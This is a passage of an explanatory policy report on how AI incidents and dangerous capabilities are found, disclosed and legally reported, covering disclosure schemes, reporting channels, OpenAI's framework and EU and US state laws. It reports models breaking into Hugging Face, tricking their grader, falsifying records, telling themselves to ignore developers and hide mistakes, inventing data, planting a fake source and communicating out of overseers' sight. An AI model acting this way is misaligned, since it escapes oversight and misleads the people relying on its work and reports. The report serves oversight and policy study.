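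The affected parties did not reliably detect what had happened. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion but could not identify the model, even with more than 17,000 recorded events to study. PyPI's software and the police spam filter blocked something harmful, but nobody there learned what had produced it until Anthropic got in touch. The university and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know anything had happened. Affected parties can sometimes see the harm quickly, but in these cases tracing it to a particular model required the developer's records.

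Continuous monitoring is much faster than searching old records, at least when somebody acts on it. OpenAI's 15 minutes in September is the best result in the table, but the company also had an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Its detection date for the Hugging Face case would be much earlier if it counted from the first employee who saw something wrong, which was 46 days before the breach began.

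Outsiders noticed first in all three cases involving customers' or testers' own use of a released model. That is partly because we know about these cases from what the finders published. In the GTG-1002 case, by contrast, Anthropic spotted the misuse in its own usage records.

### Why the table is a poor sample

The table can include only events that somebody found and made public, whether or not the law required it. According to Parekh, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's review was going more slowly than the company wanted. The twelve rows are therefore a very small fraction of the known episodes. The rest are not necessarily as serious. Some come from exercises in which the companies deliberately provoked misbehaviour, and Anthropic searched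 481 million records and found no more break-ins of the same severity.

The recorded delays are also biased. Suppose that half of all incidents come to light after three months and the other half after fourteen. A table compiled six months after a group of incidents would include only the faster half and put the typical delay at three months. Some affected people may never find out. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, and the company said it could not notify those users. The bias can also run the other way. Anthropic's first large search found a year's worth of old cases at once, and a company that searches every week should find new ones much sooner.

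Companies that search hard and publish the results will look worse than companies that don't. Anthropic accounts for four of the twelve rows, largely because it went through its old records and disclosed what it found. A developer with no rows may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

Most of the rows cover things models did unasked in training or testing, often with their usual safeguards switched off. They provide little evidence of how long an unknown ability can stay hidden in a product on sale. A company can search its records for connections to outside websites, but it has no equally simple sign to search for when a customer gets a model to do something new. The cipher and Chrome cases provide the closest evidence, and people heard about them because one finder wanted recognition and the others wanted a bounty.

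## How finders report a new capability

The outside researchers who built a Chrome exploit with ChatGPT could claim a bug bounty, a reward that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. ChatGPT's ability to help build the exploit was also worth reporting, but the bounty covered only the flaws in Chrome, and there is no equally obvious place to report that kind of finding.

Security researchers follow a routine called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw in a program privately tells the company that makes it. If the flaw affects several companies, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to all of them. The finder stays quiet for an agreed period, often 45 or 90 days, while the company confirms the flaw and writes a patch. The finder then publishes the details so that users know to install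 the patch and other researchers can learn from the mistake. The company has a strong reason to act because the finder may publish at the deadline even if the company has done nothing.

### A version for AI capabilities

In June 2024 a group of policy researchers adapted this routine to AI and called it *coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities*. A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, can do serious harm as well as good. The researchers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society and revised the proposal as they went, so the interviews did more to shape it than to test it.

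The scheme has three roles. The *finder* is whoever first identifies the capability, such as a developer's own staff, a contracted evaluator or an independent researcher. The *coordinator*, ideally a US government office, receives reports, sorts them and passes on the serious ones. *Defenders* are those who can reduce the harm, including the developer, government agencies and companies that make DNA to order.

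The finder privately tells the developer and the coordinator. The coordinator sends the report to a working group for that type of danger, led by an agency that knows the field. The group checks the finding and organises a response, and the most serious cases go to the National Security Council. The public learns of the capability later, so that defenders have as much time as possible to prepare.

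This head start exists only if few hostile people know about the capability or few of them can use a model that has it. Both are usually true before release. Once a closed model is on sale, anyone with an account can use it, so the main protection is that few people know the method. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw access. If somebody has also published the harness, neither condition holds, and a private report gives defenders very little extra time.

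The proposal names four gaps in the American system of 2024. Evaluators lacked reliable tests and an agreed list of dangerous capabilities (the evaluation gap). Finders had reasons to keep results from the government, including fear of leaks and legal penalties (the reporting gap). No office had both the task and the staff to collect reports and pass them on (the coordination gap). For some dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own, no agency was clearly responsible for responding (the defence gap). The closest thing to a coordinator was a bureau of the Commerce Department, which took mandatory reports from developers under an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

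### Following one finding

Suppose a closed model has been on sale for six months when a microbiologist builds a harness that lets it search papers and check its own answers. She finds that the model gives beginners real help with making a dangerous toxin, but only when it uses the harness.

A finder who suspects that a system can help beginners make a toxin must first confirm it. A convincing test would compare beginners who use the system with beginners who don't, but she probably can't run one safely. Making the toxin could be a crime, and the developer's filters may suspend her account halfway through because her requests look just like a poisoner's. Her report will therefore probably rest on partial evidence.

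She then has to reach the right people at the developer. The company's security desk expects reports of break-ins and jailbreaks, and hers is neither. Staff who try to repeat her result will need the model version, the harness and the token budget. If the report form had a field only for the model's name, they would test the bare model and find nothing. The 2024 proposal calls for developers to offer a separate option for capability reports, provide staff who can check them, and publish response times.

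The developer is in the best position to check the finding, but has a commercial interest in deciding that the finding is not serious. If the developer and the finder disagree, nobody has the job of settling it. This is the main reason to send the report to a coordinator as well.

In the United States, it is still unclear who that coordinator would be. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working on proposed ways to report safety incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If one of the largest developers had no settled way to report incidents, an independent researcher is unlikely to have had one. The 2024 proposal estimated that a coordinating office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. This estimate assumes that most reports come from five to ten companies, so 15 people could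 not keep up if ordinary users began to report every surprising answer.

Finally, reports need to reach defenders. Companies that make DNA could improve their screening if they knew what to screen for, but a warning detailed enough to help them would also help a poisoner. Rival developers should be told too, since their models may give the same help in the same harness. In 2024, companies feared that sharing test results would expose trade secrets, and they didn't know whether it would break competition law.

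If nobody replies, the microbiologist has to either stay silent or publish. Publishing the harness would let others check her work, but it would also reveal the only part that was still secret. Publishing the result without the harness is probably the best compromise, though hostile readers would learn that a harness like hers is worth looking for.

### How well the software analogy holds

A patch removes a software flaw and leaves the rest of the program working, but a capability often has no patch, because the knowledge that helps a poisoner also helps a toxicologist. The developer can restrict who uses the model or filter some requests, but it cannot change a harness that somebody else built. The 90-day deadline makes much less sense for capabilities, because a company can usually write a software patch in that time, whereas better DNA screening may take years.

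A capability is also harder to define than a flaw. Many of the 66 experts independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. One official might call a capability "high" risk if it could be expected to cause ten deaths, while another might require a thousand. To address this, the proposal includes a shared scale modelled on one that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, which sorts flaws by what to do about them, from "Track" to "Act". That would help officials set priorities, but someone would still have to estimate how many deaths a capability could cause.

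The analogy with software flaws holds better for rival models. A flaw can also affect many companies' products, and CERT has long experience notifying all of them. But those companies usually share a piece of code that they can check for the flaw. A rival developer would have to test its own model in the new harness and, as with any failed test, a negative result would be weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

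Wider outside access makes both discovery and leaks more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each independent tester has a 3% chance of finding a capability, and each finder has a 10% chance of revealing it too early. Ten testers have a 26% chance of finding it and a 3% chance of leaking it. With 100 testers, the chances rise to 95% and 26%. With 200, the chance of discovery rises only to 99.8%, but the chance of a leak rises to 45%. If a trusted private channel reduced each finder's chance of leaking from 10% to 2%, the chance of a leak with 100 testers would fall to about 6%. On these numbers, a good reporting channel is a better way to limit leaks than restricting access, because it doesn't reduce the chance of discovery.

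The calculation leaves out hostile users, who search whether or not researchers are allowed to, and it treats every early disclosure as harmful. *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of a public flaw-reporting trial with the open language model OLMo, describes both sides of the trade-off. Disclosure helps users and companies that build on a model avoid a flaw, but it also helps attackers exploit it before it is fixed.

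### Forms, fields and legal fears

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels for reporting problems with AI systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had such channels. Seven of the twelve show the range:

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
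| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 |
| OpenAI's content-report form | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | 18–20 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 7 |

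The microbiologist's finding is best classed as a *hazard*, a set of conditions that may lead to harm, but none of the four company channels lists hazards. Eight of the 12 organisations have some arrangement for coordinating with others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A finder who wants to alert every affected company therefore has to fill in several forms.

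FLARE-AI is a single open-source form for reporting AI flaws. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The finder states whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. The finder can then send the report to several developers, agencies and databases at once, or download it without sending it to anyone. Sending a report to many recipients suits a common jailbreak much better than a recipe for a toxin. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

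A better reporting form does not help researchers who are afraid to use it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and some researchers feared lawsuits. Some therefore shared results only with close contacts or chose less sensitive subjects. The evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had among themselves and with other colleagues, so it shows that some researchers are afraid but not how much research has been stopped as a result.

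The 2024 paper proposes two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. Since a poisoner could claim to be a researcher, the company could let universities or non-profits vouch for people, or review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Vouching would suit the microbiologist, who has an employer, but would do much less for someone like Pliny, the pseudonymous user who solved the cipher puzzles.

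Since then, companies have made clearer progress on receiving reports than on protecting the people who send them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run reporting channels and advised on FLARE-AI, but the 2026 paper still calls safe harbours essential and treats researchers' liability as an open question.

### Employees who speak out

In 2024 no American law specifically protected AI workers who raised safety concerns, and many of them had signed non-disclosure agreements. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked for a "right to warn".

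California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects some finders. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Protected employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

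The California law is an improvement, but it works much better for some findings than for others. An employee who learns that a model gives beginners modest help with a toxin may not know whether that is a "specific and substantial" danger. The law also doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 believed they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with evaluators. If they are right, the law probably would not have covered those conversations.

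The EU's general whistleblower rules, which cover contractors as well as employees, apply to people who report breaches of the AI Act, but developing a model with a surprising ability is not in itself a breach.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI's public reporting framework followed a discovery by outsiders. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after their report, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to set rules for future cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

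OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. The company defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) gives as examples new ways of acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish every odd output.

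Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says they have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). An employee who wants a case published and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Each report is meant to cover what happened, any harm, how the company discovered it and what it will do next.

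OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Two concern the summaries that models write for themselves during long tasks. An unreleased model in the GPT-6 Astra family wrote 27 summaries containing jailbreak-like instructions to itself, such as an instruction to ignore the developer's messages. Some summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training contained instructions to hide mistakes. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) takes its title from one of these instructions, which accompanied a plan to invent missing historical data.

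In two other cases, models cheated when sourcing their answers. One was looking for figures on a California county, tried an access key left exposed online, and made up the numbers when that failed. The other found the right answer to a question about lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet to cite as a source.

The last two cases involve forbidden communication. Models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal software repository. Agents that were supposed to share a workbook using only local files put it on a public file-hosting site. OpenAI notes that exchanges like those in the repository can raise what models achieve and undermine the assumption of independent test runs, on which the usual statistics for rare behaviour depend.

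The new deadlines would have required much earlier reports in these cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery of the lake upload to 25 May, about 80 business days before publication. If the deadlines run from discovery, the one for a minor investigation would have required a report by mid-June. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

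Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told NPR that OpenAI's process "remains internal and voluntary", though he called it a step in the right direction. His objection is convincing because OpenAI decides which cases qualify, which track each one goes on and whether legal or security reasons justify a delay. An overruled employee can appeal only to the company's leaders. Outsiders cannot tell how many cases OpenAI left out, and the company warns against reading the six reports as a measure of how often misalignment happens. It hopes to agree on more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. Still, voluntary reports are much better than none, since outsiders could hardly have learned what a model in training wrote in its summaries.

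The framework's focus on misalignment is a bigger limit for reporting new capabilities. All six cases are about propensity and come from training or testing. If a customer found that GPT-6 Astra could do something dangerous when asked, the finding would not clearly count as misalignment, because the model would have followed its instructions. The microbiologist would have no more right to a public report than before.

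### What incident databases catch

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD collect reports about any company's AI systems. All three cover hazards as well as past harm, so they could list a newly found capability.

Incident databases are most useful for harms that recur. After two incidents in the AI Incident Database involving legal advice, the organisers of the OLMo trial changed the model's documentation to rule out that use. Developers can also learn from competitors' failures, which the competitors would probably not have reported to them directly.

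Incident databases are unlikely to include a capability that was discovered without an incident, as step-by-step prompting was. They may also omit a harmful use if the victim does not know that AI was involved or the company settles the matter privately. Adding up entries from several databases does not solve this, because they classify harms differently and may list the same event more than once.

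The entries may also lack the details needed to trace the cause. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems ask only for the model's name, or leave further details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers they also need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product.

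## What the law requires developers to monitor and report

Suppose a developer confirms the microbiologist's finding from the earlier example that its model, running in a harness she built, gives beginners real help with making a toxin. Nobody has made the toxin yet. The developer almost certainly does not have to report the finding under the American state laws and federal demands of late 2026. The finding is not a reportable incident under EU law either, but a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice may have to revise its risk assessment and send the new version to the regulator.

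Lawmakers have mostly required developers to report incidents that cause harm. A death or a failed power station is much easier to establish than a new capability, so this duty is easier to enforce. But it doesn't cover most newly found capabilities until someone uses one to do damage.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others based on their capabilities. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce serious risks from its development, release or use. Because the article covers use, these duties continue after release. The developer must also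 track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The microbiologist's finding has had none of these results.

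A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail on how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The safety chapter commits signatories to monitor their models after release and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering bug bounties, watching public forums and code repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, as Clio does. Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, including a version with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, but it covers only evaluators a company accepts.

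The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. It allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The code's rules on the *Model Report* matter more for new capabilities. In this report, a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities because of new tools or more computing power during use, and signs that earlier tests were inaccurate. For its most capable models, a signatory must usually send an update at least every six months anyway.

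The microbiologist's harness could fit these examples well. But the developer decides whether her result undermines its original argument, and one that had assumed users would build good harnesses might conclude that nothing had changed. When an outside discovery prompts the update, the code requires only that the developer finish it within a reasonable time.

The AI Office can also learn of a capability from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if no harm has occurred. The Commission can then demand documents and, under Article 92, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through the public API or to the source code. The microbiologist could not issue an alert, but she could try to persuade members of the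 panel to issue one.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper this is by far the strongest regime for detecting capabilities, because a regulator can investigate for itself before anyone is hurt. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them.

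### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to its opening findings, incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The duty the law imposes is much narrower than this purpose.

The statute requires developers to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain deception by a model. Deception counts only if it is aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

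The microbiologist's finding fits none of these. If the toxin could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, the finding is evidence of a catastrophic risk, but the developer has to report only the resulting harm. Only the deception clause applies without harm, and it covers a propensity rather than a capability.

The statute also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A developer would have a weak argument for applying this exclusion to the toxin, even if the recipe is in any university library, because the danger comes from the model's help in carrying it out. The argument might succeed for a model that merely summarises published papers. Harm caused in combination with other software is also excluded, but only if the model did not materially contribute, so a developer could not simply blame the harness.

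SB 53 requires a *large frontier developer* to publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and responds to incidents, but the law contains no general duty to monitor released models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer that promises to re-test its models every six months breaks the law if it doesn't, but one that promises to re-test only after its own updates doesn't have to do so when someone else builds a new harness. A developer that makes vague promises therefore has less to comply with.

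Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version. An outsider's harness does not modify the model, so it does not trigger a new report. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could help in the microbiologist's case. A developer would probably violate the law if it kept telling the public that its model could not help with toxins after confirming that it could, but this provision would not stop the developer from staying silent.

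Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

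California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large developers can incur it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 3%. A company that feared bad publicity would probably care more about that than about the California fine.

### New York, Illinois and New Mexico

New York copied most of California's definitions, including that of a critical safety incident, so a developer would not have to report the microbiologist's finding there either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference from California's law is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours under the New York State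 Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Infobae reports that an urgent warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report.

Reporting deadlines in California and New York differ in when they start as well as in length. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, even if it has not finished its own inquiry. Suppose a company finds strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and completes its investigation on 1 April. In California, it might argue that its report is due on 16 April. In New York, the report would be due on 4 March.

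New York also has an office for this work, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's financial regulator. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and the public will be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could supply some of the verification that California lacks, although the Act gives it no right of access to companies' models.

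Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and again apply only to large developers. A company that fails to file its registration statement also faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A year of those daily penalties would total $365,000, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

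The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. This is the provision in the Act most likely to help with new capabilities, because DIGIT might be able to use it to require reports of dangerous capabilities without a new law. A developer could object in court that this goes beyond what the legislature intended.

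Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to those of the other two states, but it also requires independent audits of compliance. An auditor could find that a company had not run the tests it promised in its framework, which outsiders could not otherwise know. Whether an audit would also reveal an ability the company had not tested for depends on whether the auditor can test the model or only read the paperwork.

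New Mexico's attorney general and a state lawmaker plan to introduce a bill in the session that starts in January 2027. KANW reports that the bill would require large companies to report a loss of control within 24 hours and to submit a risk assessment 30 days before they start training a frontier model. Data centres would have to warn the state of "anomalous" use by their AI customers. This is the only one of the state measures that would give a host something to watch for, but a sudden rise in computing would be a very noisy signal because it could come from a rogue agent, a popular new product or an ordinary training run.

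### Summaries of risk from internal use

California and New York also require large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. In California, developers send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the state office that receives them must agree to any other schedule, and the National Law Review reports that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

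These summaries are probably an American regulator's best chance to hear about a dangerous ability before release. If a company's staff found that an unreleased model could escape its test environment, the next summary should reflect that. But the regulator might wait up to three months for the summary, which the company would write and which would not include the underlying tests.

The summaries provide little information about the risks of models already on sale. A customer who makes a toxin with a public model is not using it internally, so the microbiologist's finding would belong in a summary only if it also changed the risk from the company's own use. Customer and internal use overlap more for hacking, because the agents the company runs on its own network can also use an ability that a customer discovers in a released model.

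### The federal demand

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted real visa applications during tests, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The task force described this as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The published accounts of the demand mention no penalty and no way of checking compliance. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill have reason to comply, but it is unclear what would happen to one that didn't.

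A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A *near miss* is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer points out that actions directed by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, do not count as the main cause of a control incident.

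These definitions cover much more than California's because they don't require injury. But they still concern propensity. Like OpenAI's reporting framework, they therefore don't cover a dangerous ability that a customer finds by asking for it.

The voluntary practices could acquire some legal force through the states. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal "guidance document" in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal document but failed to meet it would then break state law. New York has a similar provision and also requires copies of the federal reports. It is uncertain whether the October practices would qualify, since neither state has had long to consider them.

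### The regimes compared

The table leaves out Illinois, whose requirements resemble California's and New York's apart from the audits.

| Regime | Who is covered | Duty to monitor after release | What is reportable | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Yes, with suggested methods in the code | Serious incidents; under the code, also updated Model Reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
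| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Only what a large developer's own framework promises | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in emergencies | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California; DIGIT may add requirements | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | DIGIT; a suitable authority in emergencies | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
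| New Mexico proposal | Large AI companies; data centres | Data centres watch for unusual use | Loss of control | 24 hours | New office in the state justice department | Civil penalties and the state's costs |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | AI developers | None stated | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials; process still in design in October | None stated |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers training and testing advanced agents | Keep tamper-resistant logs | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | The three agencies | None |

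The European, Californian and New York reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so they do not limit the time before discovery, which made up most of the delay in the 2026 cases. Even if the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police had been reportable, a 72-hour rule would have cut the total delay only from 81 days to 75.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it a reason not to search old records, since it may find something it must report. The EU code partly corrects this by committing signatories to monitor. California's law does so only if the company's own framework is specific about monitoring.

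### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's reporting law had been in force for six months. State officials said that the breach did not meet the law's mandatory threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The statute largely explains this, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

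The deception clause fits the episode most closely. The agents used a message board that nobody had authorised, tried to trick the program that graded them, and added false entries to some of their own records. The test was supposed to measure hacking, so arguably it was not "designed to elicit" deception. But the state would also have to show that the agents meant to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it could show this, and the officials' reading is the safer one. That reading is still unsatisfactory for a law that lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe might happen.

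The answer would probably have been the same under New York's law, which uses the same definition. The breach would almost certainly have counted as a control incident under the federal practices, had they existed.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, but it may have done so out of caution rather than because it had to. The incident could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, which would make the first report due within five days. The breach happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

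Faster deadlines would have made no difference here, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after it understood that its agents were responsible. If the breach had been reportable everywhere, the first reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. The missed opportunities came in May and June, when there were warning signs that only a duty to report near misses would have covered.

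### Proposals to close the gaps

GovAI recommends such a duty and wants it to cover events in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, which EU law does not require. It calls for more reliable ways of identifying which company's agent did something, and for rules on which records developers must keep. Developers would have to plan fixes, regulators would check that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. A pilot scheme would give companies some legal protection in return for early, candid reports.

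GovAI argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government testers, which suggests important gaps in the reporting laws. This evidence is weaker than it looks because California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public would not have learned of an incident from a report even if a company had filed one. The state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, should show whether it has received any reports. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence of a gap, because officials have said that it fell outside the law.

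Hoefer notes why companies may need the legal protection. A candid report may record what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and this would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. Confidentiality helps only partly, since a state attorney general may read the report. But the protection could let a careless company avoid blame by reporting quickly, so a pilot seems wiser than a permanent rule.

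Near-miss reporting would still not settle the microbiologist's case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have resulted in harm but did not. Her experiment may not qualify, because she never intended to hurt anyone. A regulator could stretch the definition to include it, but a separate category for dangerous capabilities would be clearer. The industry already has a model for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", but that details of its use are unclear.

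Other industries also offer precedents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for mandatory reporting of AI incidents after release and compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation, and dual-use research in the life sciences. Dual-use research is the most useful comparison for capabilities because its overseers consider what a result would let someone do before anyone does it.

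*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's general approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the law trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose evidence, and governments then verify their claims. The report concedes that California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state must improve its ability to evaluate models. It also counts how incoming reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape the system for years.

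The main weakness in this defence is that California may be unable to verify anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lacks a systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter regulation, but the text of the law supports its objection, because SB 53 gives no state office the power to test a model, as the Commission can. The Carnegie report mostly describes what the approach needs rather than what the statute provides. Some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and the California office that receives the reports.

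### Models below the frontier

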